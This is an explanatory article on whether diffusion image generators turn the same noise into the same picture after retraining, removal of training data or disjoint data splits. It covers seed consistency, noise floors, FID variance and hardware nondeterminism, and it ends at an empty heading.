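# Do diffusion models draw the same picture when their training data change?

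## What would it mean for an image generator to be stable?

A diffusion model is a type of generative model, a program that trains on examples and then produces new ones resembling them. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) calls diffusion the dominant method for generating audiovisual media, and scientists also use it to model proteins and design drugs. In a typical image generator, the user types a text prompt, the software generates a large array of random numbers, and the model turns that array into a picture over many small steps.

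Suppose a company trains an image generator twice, the second time without the works of one painter, and asks both versions for the same picture. If the two results look nearly alike, the generator is stable under that change to its data. A precise definition must also specify what changed between the two models, what stayed the same, and how to measure "alike", all of which depend on how these models work.

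### Training and sampling

Diffusion starts with a process that adds random noise to an image, a little at a time, until nothing of the image remains. This process involves no learning. The model has to run it backwards. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes several equivalent mathematical ways to do this, and denoising is the simplest to follow.

One step of training goes like this. The software picks an image x₀ from the training set and a noise level σ, both at random. It draws an array z of Gaussian noise, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, and forms the noisy image x = x₀ + σz. The network receives x and σ and outputs an estimate of the clean image. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly, so as to shrink the squared error of that estimate, and starts again with another image and fresh noise. With f for the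 denoiser, which is the network that makes these estimates, the quantity that training reduces at noise level σ is

L(σ) = E ‖ f(x₀ + σz, σ) − x₀ ‖²

where E stands for the average over training images and noise draws. This is the form that Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use. The network that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained outputs an estimate of the noise instead. The difference is mostly bookkeeping, since subtracting the estimated noise from x leaves an estimate of the image.

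When the noise is heavy, many different clean images could have produced the same x. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which looks like a blur. A single pass through the denoiser therefore does not give a good picture, so generation has to be gradual.

What makes the gradual route work is a link between denoising and probability. Let p(x; σ) be the probability density of noisy images at level σ. The gradient of its logarithm, known as the score, points in the direction in which x becomes more probable fastest. For the best possible denoiser, a result called Tweedie's formula gives

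∇ log p(x; σ) = ( f(x, σ) − x ) / σ²

The arrow from the noisy picture to the denoiser's estimate is the score, up to a known factor. So a network trained only to remove noise from pictures contains a description of the whole distribution of pictures. In a plain diffusion model, the training images can therefore affect the output only through f.

Sampling, the generation of a new image, begins with pure noise at a large σ. At each step the denoiser estimates the clean image, and the sampler moves the current picture part of the way towards that estimate while lowering the noise level from σ to some smaller σ′:

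x′ = f(x, σ) + (σ′/σ) · ( x − f(x, σ) )

For instance, going from σ = 10 to σ′ = 8 keeps 80% of the gap between the current picture and the denoiser's estimate. The denoiser then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner picture, and this repeats until σ reaches zero.

Nothing in this procedure is random after the starting noise. Ho and colleagues' original sampler instead adds fresh noise after every step except the last. They used 1,000 steps, so each picture required the starting array of noise and 999 more. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network works with either kind of sampler. Their update rule multiplies the fresh noise by a coefficient, and setting that coefficient to zero gives DDIM, a deterministic sampler in which the starting noise alone determines the image. Most comparisons between separately trained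 models use a deterministic sampler because it leaves fewer random numbers to match.

### One formula, three questions

An output of a diffusion model can be written as

y = G(θ(D, r), ε, c)

D is the training data, and r is the training randomness: the initial weights, the order of the images, the noise drawn during training, and small hardware effects. Training on D with r produces the weights θ. The sampling noise ε is every random number used in generation: the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds later. The sampling procedure G turns θ, ε and the prompt c into the picture y. A trained model's sampling map is the function from ε and c to y.

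People who ask whether a generator "gives the same picture again" may be asking about any of three changes, and evidence about one does not settle the question for the others.

When a user presses "generate" again, the model stays the same, but the software takes a new seed, the integer from which a pseudo-random generator computes the noise ε, and another picture appears. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) examines the seed's influence on some 46 million images made with 1,024 seeds and two text-to-image models. A classifier trained to identify the seed behind a picture was right more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to give greyscale images whatever the prompt, and for a given kind of object the seed largely fixed its position and size. The seed matters this much because the sampler starts from a different array, which changes the denoiser's first estimates, and all the later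 ones build on those. The random numbers are there to produce this variety, so it is not a sign of instability.

Changing r means retraining the network on exactly the same images. The new network has different weights, but only experiments can show whether it also draws different pictures.

Changing D, the training set, can mean anything from replacing every image to removing a single photograph. The question about the painter also concerns a change to D. Answering it requires a leave-one-out counterfactual, which is the picture the model would have made from the same noise and prompt if it had been trained without that painter's work.

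To isolate the effect of D, an experimenter has to give both models the same ε and the same c. Otherwise the difference between the pictures mixes the effect of the data with the much larger effect of a new seed. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) attached nine small add-on networks, each trained on the images of one artificial artist or character, to a fixed base model, then removed one that was unrelated to the prompt. With their own methods of combining the add-ons, the picture moved by at most 0.025 on a scale where a new noise seed moved it by 0.17, so changing the seed as well would have hidden the effect of the removal. The sampler has to match too. Song and colleagues found that pictures from one starting noise keep their main features when the number of steps changes under DDIM, but not under the original noise-adding sampler.

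To define a counterfactual, Murata and colleagues hold r fixed by rerunning the same procedure with the same random numbers. This is harder than it sounds, because removing one image changes the contents of the training batches even when the seed is the same. In ordinary training, the two runs can therefore drift apart for reasons that have little to do with what the missing image showed.

### Single pictures and whole distributions

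The formula describes one picture at a time. Researchers who develop generators often care about something else, namely whether a large set of outputs resembles a large set of real images. The usual score for this is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes both sets through Inception, an older image-recognition network, and summarises the resulting features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Then

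FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

with lower values meaning closer agreement. As Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, point out, FID is a property of the whole set (in their case 50,000 generated images) and never of any one image.

A generator can be stable in one sense and not in the other. A second model could treat the noise array as a point, rotate it about the origin, and then do exactly what the first model does. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after rotation, so the two models produce the same population of pictures and have the same expected FID, yet they produce different pictures from almost any particular ε. Wang and colleagues note that older generators such as GANs and variational autoencoders can differ in this way, and that their maps from noise to image vary from run to run. Separately trained diffusion models, by contrast, often turn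 the same noise into nearly the same image, a property called seed consistency.

Conversely, Dufour and colleagues observe that diffusion models with near-identical maps from noise to image can differ by a percent or more in FID. FID also depends on the input noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* reports that the same Stable Diffusion 2.0 model scored 21.60 with one seed for all 10,000 prompts and 31.97 with another. A steady FID therefore cannot show that a given picture would stay the same if the training data changed. Assessing an artist's complaint about a particular image requires comparing individual images.

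### How far apart are two pictures?

The most direct measure is pixel distance. It treats each picture as a list of colour values, subtracts one list from the other, and squares the differences. The distance is either the square root of their sum or their average (the mean squared error). Image size affects the result, so Dai and Gifford first scale every image to 256 × 256 pixels. Pixel distance doesn't account for content. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every value, although a viewer would see the same pattern.

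Other measures compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, arranged so that similar images get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus that. Two networks supply most of the embeddings in this field. CLIP trained on images together with their captions, while DINOv2 trained on images alone. The figures of 0.025 and 0.17 above are DINOv2 distances.

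CLIP and DINOv2 similarity can disagree badly. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched large image collections for pairs with CLIP similarity above 0.95 but DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. The pairs they found had plain visual differences, but someone who had only the CLIP number would call the images almost identical.

The captions are probably part of the reason. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model and a DINO model (the predecessor of DINOv2) with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. CLIP similarity depended on the type of object and any text in the picture, while DINO similarity depended on colours and style. So if leaving out a painter changed a picture's palette and brushwork but not its subject, CLIP distance might barely register the change. A finding of "no change" is more convincing when several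 measures agree, and Dai and Gifford repeat their analysis with four.

The same distances can detect memorisation, in which a model reproduces a training image nearly unchanged. Minimising the training loss can cause this. On a finite training set, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss is a weighted average of the training images, and sampling with it would reproduce one of them. Real networks usually don't reach that minimum. To check for copying, researchers find the training image nearest to each output. Wang and colleagues did this for their face models and found that the outputs were closer to those of a separately trained model than to any training image, which rules out copying as the explanation for the resemblance between the models' outputs.

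The distance from a generated picture to its nearest training image does not measure that image's influence. The picture can come out the same without that image, and it may depend on other training images that it doesn't resemble.

### The noise floor

Suppose an experimenter removes a painter's work, retrains the model, feeds in the same noise and prompt, and gets a different picture. The painter's absence may have caused the change, but retraining on the full collection might have changed the picture just as much. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training on identical data can return a different model, so θ(D), the model trained on data D, is best thought of as a random variable, and one draw from each of two distributions is weak evidence that the distributions differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training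 Data Attribution* (2026) splits any measurement on a retrained model into its average over training runs, which depends on the data, and a deviation with mean zero, which comes from randomness in the particular run.

The noise floor is the difference that retraining on unchanged data already produces. For a distance d, two independent draws of training randomness r and r′, and a removed part u of the data, the two quantities to compare are

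floor: d( G(θ(D, r), ε, c), G(θ(D, r′), ε, c) )

removal: d( G(θ(D, r), ε, c), G(θ(D∖u, r′), ε, c) )

where D∖u is the data without u. If the removal distance is typically no larger than the floor, the experiment has detected no effect of u. That is weaker than showing there is none.

If the run-to-run scatter is equally large with and without u, the size of the effect can be found by subtracting the squared distances and taking the square root. Suppose that, over many runs, the root-mean-square pixel distance is 0.05 for plain retraining and 0.06 for retraining without u. The average picture has then moved by √(0.06² − 0.05²), or about 0.033, which is over three times the 0.01 found by subtracting the distances directly.

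Dufour and colleagues measured how much FID varies by chance. They trained 25 copies of one model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and scored each copy with ten sampling seeds. The average FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44 across copies (about 1.3% of the average) and 0.14 across sampling seeds within a copy. With larger models and longer training, the relative spread mostly stayed between 1 and 2%. When they varied one source of randomness at a time, the noise drawn during training contributed most to the spread, followed by the initial weights and then the order of the data.

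They also retrained 24 times with all of those draws fixed, so that only tiny differences in multi-processor arithmetic remained. The weights still differed by about 5 to 6% of their norm, but FID hardly changed. Comparing two networks' weights is evidently a poor way to tell whether their outputs differ. The 1.3% figure applies to one family of models and to a score for whole sets of images. An experimenter comparing single pictures needs a separate floor, measured with the same distance used for the comparison.

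Some experiments instead use random deletion as the control. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) tests methods meant to find influential training items by deleting the items they pick, retraining from scratch, and generating again from the same seeds. It then compares the resulting change with the change caused by random deletions. This control accounts for both random variation between training runs and the general effect of having less data, so it can help show whether the chosen items mattered more than others. Testing whether removing data matters at all requires a comparison with retraining on the full set.

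Averages can also hide the effect of changing the training data. In a small regression example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one training point changed the distribution of predictions more than removing any other. It made the results of retraining far more scattered but moved the average prediction only modestly, and removing a different point moved the average most. An experimenter who retrained once, or looked only at the mean, could easily have missed the added scatter.

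## Does retraining on the same data give the same pictures?

A diffusion model retrained on the same images usually draws nearly the same picture from the same sampling noise, even though its training starts from different random weights. There is good evidence for this in small models trained on tiny photographs, but much less for large text-to-image generators. The evidence is also only about how the pictures look. Reproducing an identical file is harder and can fail even without retraining.

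### Why the data could fix the sampling map

Yang Song and colleagues raised this idea in 2021, before the systematic tests, in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. A deterministic sampler can run in reverse to turn an image into a noise array, and they proposed that this encoding depends on the data and not on the particular network.

The argument starts from the fact that the denoising loss has a single best answer. Let m(x, σ) be the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x, weighted by how likely each one is. For any denoiser f, the loss splits into two parts:

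L(σ) = E ‖ f(x, σ) − m(x, σ) ‖² + E ‖ m(x, σ) − x₀ ‖²

The second part does not depend on f, so training can lower the loss only by bringing f closer to m. If two networks each come within δ of the lowest possible loss, the root-mean-square difference between their outputs is at most 2√δ, even if their weights have nothing in common. Since a deterministic sampler uses only f and the starting noise, two networks with the same f turn the same noise into the same picture.

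The argument's weak point is m, which depends on which clean images are averaged. If these are just the training images, m is the denoiser that reproduces them, and networks that draw new pictures have not fully learned it. The argument does not establish what they have learned instead. The networks would agree if they had all come close to the m of the wider population from which the training images came, but only experiments can show whether they have. Small differences in f can also grow during sampling, for instance when a half-formed picture could still become either a dog or a horse.

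Older generators lack even this constraint. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns noise into an image in a single pass, while a second learns to tell generated images from real ones. That training signal depends on the population of outputs, so the rotation described earlier doesn't change the generator's loss. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder to compress images into short lists of numbers and a decoder to restore them. If those numbers follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the encoder can rotate them and the decoder can undo the rotation without changing the loss. The same rotation would increase a diffusion model's loss, because the noise is added to the picture pixel by pixel, and a denoiser suited to rotated inputs would do worse on the real ones.

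### Small models, trained many times

The first systematic comparison came from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, a study first presented at the ICML conference in 2024. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 arrays of starting noise and used only deterministic samplers. To compare the two pictures from each array, they used SSCD, a network built for detecting copied images, which turns a picture into an embedding. Their reproducibility score is the share of noise arrays for which the cosine similarity of the two embeddings exceeds 0.6:

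RP = P( cos( SSCD(y₁), SSCD(y₂) ) > 0.6 )

Pictures with a similarity of 0.4 already look very much alike, so the threshold is fairly strict.

The seven models in the main comparison all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs of ten kinds of object. Most were U-Nets, which process an image with convolutions at several resolutions, but one was a transformer. They also differed in how they added noise during training, in their loss functions and in their samplers, and two generated a picture in a single step. The least similar pair of models still had a reproducibility score of 0.7. On a second test, which requires the average colour value to differ by less than 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, the lowest score was 0.68.

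So even in the worst case, about 70% of noise arrays gave two pictures that passed the copy-detection test. The score doesn't measure how far apart the pictures were for the other 30%, because it only counts how many pairs pass a threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe the outputs as "nearly identical", which is fair for most noise arrays but not all.

The extended comparison covered 20 set-ups, and every pair scored above 0.6. Some of that agreement is unsurprising. Four of the models came from distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher in fewer steps, and three of those had the same teacher. Other pairs differed only in the sampler. The seven main models avoid the distillation problem, since no two of them share a teacher and none is another's teacher.

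The agreement also holds for noise arrays that lie between the tested ones. Zhang and colleagues picked three arrays that produced pictures of three different classes, placed a 100 × 100 grid of points on the plane through them, and generated a picture from each point. They coloured each point by which of the three original pictures its result most resembled. Three different architectures produced maps with very similar regions.

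In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures with one trained model and trained a second model on those pictures alone. The reproducibility score between the two models was 0.80. Because the training data changed, this is not a pure retraining test, but the result fits the view that the distribution of images determines the sampling map. Someone with enough of a model's outputs may therefore be able to copy its sampling map without access to its weights.

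Other groups had released most of the networks in the comparison, so the architecture, training recipe and training randomness all varied together. That makes the agreement more striking, but it does not isolate the effect of training randomness. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating it in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. They trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 with one architecture and one recipe. Different networks' pictures from the same noise were often impossible to tell apart by eye, and the pixel distance between two models' pictures was far smaller with matching noise than with different noise. They called this seed consistency, and relied on it when testing a method for finding influential training images. Their sampler added fresh noise at every step, so they had to match the whole sequence of noise arrays, not just the first.

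Comparing against pictures made from different noise is a weak test, though. Passing it shows that two models use the noise in much the same way, but their pictures can be much more alike than a random pair and still differ in ways that matter to an artist.

Zhang and colleagues found no comparable agreement among GANs or VAEs. They tested two kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10 and two kinds of VAE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and concluded that these models had failed to capture the distribution of the data. The disagreement alone doesn't show this, because two GANs could both match the distribution perfectly and still turn the same noise into different pictures, for example if one rotated the noise first. Zhang and colleagues also note an exception from earlier theoretical work, which showed that a VAE's encoding can be unique if its hidden variables follow a suitably structured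 distribution.

Seed consistency has limits even on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also used their models to fill in missing parts of images, a task called inpainting. They removed the central 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture, and used a sampler that nudges each step towards agreement with the visible pixels. Results still agreed fairly well among U-Nets and among transformers, but agreement between the two types fell. For one test image, the scores between types stayed above 0.5, while for another they dropped below 0.3. One likely reason is that this sampler also uses the denoiser's derivative, and two functions with nearly equal values can have quite different slopes. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that inpainting gives the denoiser inputs unlike those used in training.

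### The Stable Diffusion versions are relatives

For models that take a text prompt, both groups used released versions of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned images from the web. Georgiev and colleagues found that different versions given the same seed produced pictures that looked much more alike than pictures from different seeds. But these versions are not independent models, because version 1-2 continued the training of version 1-1, and versions 1-3 and 1-4 both continued from version 1-2.

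Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement using 1,000 noise arrays, a single prompt (an astronaut riding a horse) and a looser similarity threshold of 0.4. Versions 1-3 and 1-4, which share both a parent and the subset of LAION-5B used in their last stage of training, scored 0.63. The scores among versions 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3, which had trained on different subsets, were all below 0.21. With different noise, the scores were close to zero. Some pictures from versions 1-3 and 1-4 were mirror images of each other, perhaps because the training software flips images at random.

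Version 1-3 is a direct continuation of version 1-2, yet the two agreed on fewer than 21% of the noise arrays. A shared starting point is evidently not enough to produce strong agreement, so the common training data probably explain much of the 0.63. Even at 0.63, the pictures from more than a third of the noise arrays failed the looser test. The common parent may also have raised the score, so 0.63 could be too high an estimate for two models trained separately from the start.

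A clean test would train one large text-to-image model twice, from scratch, on the same captioned images. Neither group did this, and it would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues report agreement among models trained on ImageNet with class labels instead of prompts, again with the threshold lowered to 0.4. For the generators people use, seed consistency under full retraining is still an extrapolation from smaller models and related versions.

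### Getting exactly the same image back

Someone who wants to regenerate a particular picture usually has the original weights and doesn't need to retrain the model. Even then, using the same prompt and seed may not be enough. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-image models, four of them diffusion models, with the weights, prompt and seed fixed. Repeating a run on the same graphics processor (GPU) with the same settings gave an image that was identical down to the last bit. But most models gave a different image when they generated it as part of a batch, as commercial services do to save time.

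The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the batch size and the hardware, and the tiny differences this causes can grow over dozens of sampling steps until they are visible.

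Conde and colleagues measured the differences with structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. These are their averages for the four diffusion models with 16-bit numbers:

| Model | Alone or in a batch, same GPU | Same image on another type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 0.999 | 0.699 |
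| HiDream-O1 | 1.000 | 0.913 |

Stability under one change evidently does little to predict stability under another. FLUX 3 Klein's images hardly changed with batching but changed a lot on a different GPU. HiDream-O1 gave bit-identical images at every batch size with 16-bit numbers, but its similarity fell to 0.686 when Conde and colleagues switched to an 8-bit format. SDXL's figure in the table is for fp16, which keeps more digits than bf16. With bf16, the similarity between its single and batched images was 0.876, and none of the 2,504 batched images exactly matched its single counterpart.

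Most of the new images were as good as the old ones. Exceptions included a scoreboard from Qwen-Image-2.1 that had the right digits when generated alone and wrong ones in a batch. Many of the prompts asked for fine stripes, grids and digits, where small numerical errors show most easily, so ordinary prompts may well give smaller differences.

To regenerate an image exactly, then, a user has to record:

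- the weights of the denoiser, and of the networks that encode the prompt and decode the finished picture
- the prompt, the image size and the guidance scale
- the sampler, the number of steps and the noise level at each step
- the noise arrays themselves, or the seed along with the random-number generator and its version
- the number format, the batch size, the type of GPU and the software versions

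The guidance scale is a number w that strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the denoiser makes one estimate with the prompt c and another without it, and the sampler uses

f(x, σ) + w · ( f(x, σ, c) − f(x, σ) )

in place of a single estimate. Changing w changes the picture even if everything else stays the same. A seed alone is not a complete record of the noise either, because another generator can compute different numbers from the same integer. For some of their comparisons between GPUs, Conde and colleagues supplied both with the same starting noise and the same encoded prompt.

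A researcher might compare pictures from the full model with pictures from a model trained without a painter's work. If the two models run on different types of GPU, part of the difference between the pictures may come from the hardware.

### How much FID varies between runs

FID can vary between training runs even when single pictures barely change, because a slight shift common to many pictures can change the score even if nobody would notice it in any one of them. Among the 25 networks of Dufour and colleagues, the best combination of training and sampling seed had an FID of 33.59 and the worst 35.69. A lucky training run reached a given FID with as little as half the computation of an unlucky one.

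Guidance can reduce this variation. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance scale separately for every combination of seeds, the average FID fell to 7.42 and the standard deviation between training runs fell to 0.050. That is 0.67% of the average, about half the relative variation without guidance. Eight of the 25 networks also moved five or more places in the ranking.

*NoiseRater* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether some training noise is more useful than other noise, reports much smaller variation between runs. The standard deviation of FID across repeated runs was only 0.02 to 0.13, on averages of about 56 to 62. But every run resumed from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a network that had already trained for 400,000 steps, and continued for another 80,000. The runs therefore shared their initial weights and everything the network had learned by that point.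 The study also used only two or three runs per setting, and a smaller network than the 25-run experiment.

Their relative variation is about 0.03% to 0.2%, compared with roughly 1.3% for the 25 networks trained from scratch without guidance. Zhao and colleagues wanted to compare two methods for the last stage of training, and continuing from a shared checkpoint is a reasonable way to do that. But for an experiment that removes a painter's work and retrains from the beginning, a noise floor measured this way would probably be far too low, and ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the removal.

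## Do models trained on different images draw the same pictures?

Two diffusion models that share no training images can still turn the same sampling noise into nearly the same picture if their training sets are large enough and are random parts of one collection. For small photographs of faces, "large enough" means roughly tens of thousands of images per model. With only a few hundred, each model usually reproduces its own training images, so the two outputs have little in common.

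The standard experiment divides a collection of images into disjoint splits, trains one model on each and gives both models the same noise. The two models also differ in their training randomness. If their pictures match, neither the choice of images nor the training randomness can have mattered much. A mismatch has to be judged against the noise floor, because training randomness alone could have caused it.

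### Two halves of one collection

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels. The two training sets in each pair contained the same number of images, from 1 to 100,000, and shared none. The researchers also removed near-duplicates so that slightly different versions of one photograph could not appear in both sets.

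With up to 100 images each, the two networks reproduced training images almost exactly, and their outputs showed different people. With 1,000, an output still resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the networks drew nearly identical faces that no longer resembled any image in either training set.

To check this beyond a few examples, Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the pixel values of many images. They compared the two networks' pictures from the same noise with each other, and each picture with its closest training image. As the training sets grew, the networks' pictures became more similar to each other and less similar to their closest training images. At 100,000 images, the pictures resembled each other more than any training image, so copying can't explain the match. The networks also removed noise just as well from unseen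 faces as from the faces they had trained on.

Networks trained on photographs of bedrooms showed the same overall pattern, although those trained on 100 images produced patchworks of pieces from several training images. The main experiments used a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and both networks received the same noise. Two networks of a different design, each trained on 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, also produced nearly identical pictures with a deterministic sampler.

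The agreement is not perfect even with 100,000 faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one case where the two networks started from the same noise but diverged about halfway through sampling and produced different faces. CelebA also contains many photographs of the same celebrities, so a person can appear in both halves even though no photograph does.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement between two models doesn't show that either has learned the right distribution. Let f_S be the denoiser that results from training on split S, and let f̄ be the average of such denoisers over many possible splits. With m now standing for the ideal denoiser for the wider population of images, the expected error is

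E ‖ f_S − m ‖² = E ‖ f_S − f̄ ‖² + ‖ f̄ − m ‖²

The first term on the right is the variance, which measures how much the denoiser depends on the particular training set. The second is the squared bias, an error that all such denoisers share. For two independently drawn splits S and T,

E ‖ f_S − f_T ‖² = 2 E ‖ f_S − f̄ ‖²

A split experiment therefore measures only the variance. Kadkhodaie and colleagues state this explicitly and define generalisation as variance close to zero, regardless of the bias.

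Different models can make similar errors, so two models could agree closely and both be wrong. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained three types of model on 100,000 points that formed a spiral in two dimensions. They knew the exact formula for this distribution, so they could calculate the correct score everywhere. All three types made a similar mistake, moving points fairly directly towards the centre when the correct paths followed the curve.

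The variance is still the right measure of whether pictures depend on particular training images. It is zero if every split leads to the same denoiser, even a bad one.

### How many images it takes

With very little data, the results follow from the copying denoiser, the weighted average of training images that minimises the training loss. For training images x₁, …, x_n, it is

f(x, σ) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

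and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. As σ falls, the training image closest to x gains weight at the expense of the others, until the estimate is practically that image. The sampler then ends there.

Two networks that learn this function from the same images will produce the same training image from the same noise. If they learn it from disjoint splits, they can't, because neither was trained on the other's images. Agreement in very small experiments therefore depends on whether the two models shared training data.

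Zhang and colleagues studied the case of shared data. They trained U-Nets of several sizes on subsets of CIFAR-10 and tracked their reproducibility score as the subsets grew. Alongside it they computed a generalisation score,

GL = 1 − P( maxᵢ cos( SSCD(y), SSCD(xᵢ) ) > 0.6 )

which is the share of outputs y that the copy-detection network does not match to any training image. With few images, reproducibility was high and generalisation was close to zero. The networks' outputs also matched those that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the formula for the copying denoiser, which is strong evidence that the networks had learned something close to it.

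Reproducibility fell as the number of training images grew. It recovered only when the training set was large enough for the models to produce new pictures, and the two scores then rose together. The drop would make sense if the networks could no longer store every training image but the images were still too few to determine what they should learn instead. In that range, the details of each training run probably matter more.

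The number of images at which the transition happens depends on the network and how it is trained. Zhang and colleagues found that 16,384 images were too few for a model that started from random weights. They trained another model on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred kinds of object, and then adjusted only some of its layers on CIFAR-10. With 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, its pictures were close to those it produced after training on all 50,000.

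Small changes to the architecture can also change what a model draws. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) compares slight variants of a U-Net trained on the same 1,000 CelebA faces. A U-Net's receptive field is the area of the noisy picture that can influence one pixel of the estimate. Variants with too large a receptive field produced exact copies of training faces, while others drew new faces.

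In experiments by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, networks needed more training images at higher resolutions before they denoised unseen images about as well as familiar ones. The increase was much smaller from 80 × 80 to 160 × 160 pixels than from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80. That is mildly encouraging for larger pictures, although similar denoising performance on familiar and unseen images is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of two models' outputs.

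### A replication, and splits that differ on purpose

Wang and colleagues repeated the split experiment with a deterministic sampler and two architectures. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two disjoint sets of 30,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection of portraits, at 32 × 32 pixels. All four networks drew similar pictures from the same noise, even when both the training images and the architecture differed.

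They also varied the size of the splits from 300 to 30,000 images, and used animal faces, churches, bedrooms, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as well as portraits. For each output, they measured the distance to the nearest image in the model's own split and in the other split. A model that copies should produce images much closer to its own split, and models trained on 1,000 images or fewer did. In the portrait experiments at 64 × 64 pixels, the two distances did not differ statistically once the splits had more than 3,000 images.

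The models stopped copying training images well before their pictures closely matched. At 3,000 images, the generated portraits looked rather like an average face, with smooth skin and plain backgrounds. Pictures from models trained on different splits kept getting more similar up to 30,000 images. The transformers' pictures matched across splits more closely than the U-Nets' did at every size.

More data mainly reduced differences between the models' pictures in broad patterns of light and dark. Differences in finer patterns stayed about the same or grew, possibly because models trained on small sets draw too little fine detail for it to differ much.

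Random splits of one collection have nearly the same statistics, so Wang and colleagues tested how much this similarity matters by dividing the portraits unevenly. They sorted the portraits by one principal component, a pattern of light and dark that the photographs contain in varying amounts, and formed groups of 3,000 from the bottom, middle and top of the range. They formed a fourth group with half its images from each end. The bottom and top groups have different averages. The mixed and middle groups should have similar averages but very different spreads.

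Models trained on these groups agreed less than models trained on two random splits, and the bottom and top groups produced especially large differences. This happened with both architectures, and again when Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets on 10,000 images per group. Replacing every photograph therefore changes the pictures only a little if the new photographs are statistically like the old ones, and more if they are not.

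Models trained on very different subjects can still draw pictures that bear some resemblance to each other. Zhang and colleagues found striking similarities between pictures from a CIFAR-100 model and a CIFAR-10 model given the same noise, although the two datasets contain different kinds of object. They suggest that the noise tends to determine low-level features such as colour even when the subject changes. They judged the similarity by eye, so their finding is hard to compare with the results for portraits.

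### Disagreement near the finished image

Two models can draw similar pictures from pure noise and still differ in the small corrections they make to a nearly clean picture. Pavlova and Wei tested this with models trained on disjoint sets of 100,000 CelebA faces. They first confirmed that the models drew similar faces from pure noise. Then they added a controlled amount of noise to clean photographs and denoised them with both models.

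At heavy noise, the two models' score vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and their pictures became more alike as denoising went on. The pictures then moved apart at light noise. At the lightest noise, σ = 0.001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the cosine similarity of the score vectors was only 0.55, an angle of about 57 degrees.

This disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the corrections involved are tiny. Noise of σ = 0.001 typically changes a pixel by about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The two models' outputs looked alike to the eye at every noise level. The sampler that Kadkhodaie and colleagues used stops at σ = 0.05, so their matching faces did not depend on how the networks behaved at 0.001.

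The denoisers are also not very good in this range. Pavlova and Wei found that denoising barely brought images closer to the original photographs at σ = 0.05 and moved them further away at lower noise levels. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors particular to each network. Comparing models trained on the same faces would show how much of it comes from training randomness, but Pavlova and Wei compared only models trained on different faces.

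More data raised the similarity, but only up to a point. For models trained on 1,000 faces or fewer, the similarity at light noise fell towards zero. For those trained on at least 10,000, it fell no lower than about 0.55 to 0.60. Models of a second type, trained to match the score directly, also diverged at light noise, though less sharply.

Samplers settle fine detail last, when little noise remains, so the loss of agreement at light noise fits Wang and colleagues' finding that fine detail is slower to become consistent. The loss hardly matters to someone comparing two pictures by eye, but it could matter for uses that depend on small corrections, such as cleaning up medical scans. For those uses, a good match between pictures generated from pure noise would be false reassurance.

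### Which random numbers have to match?

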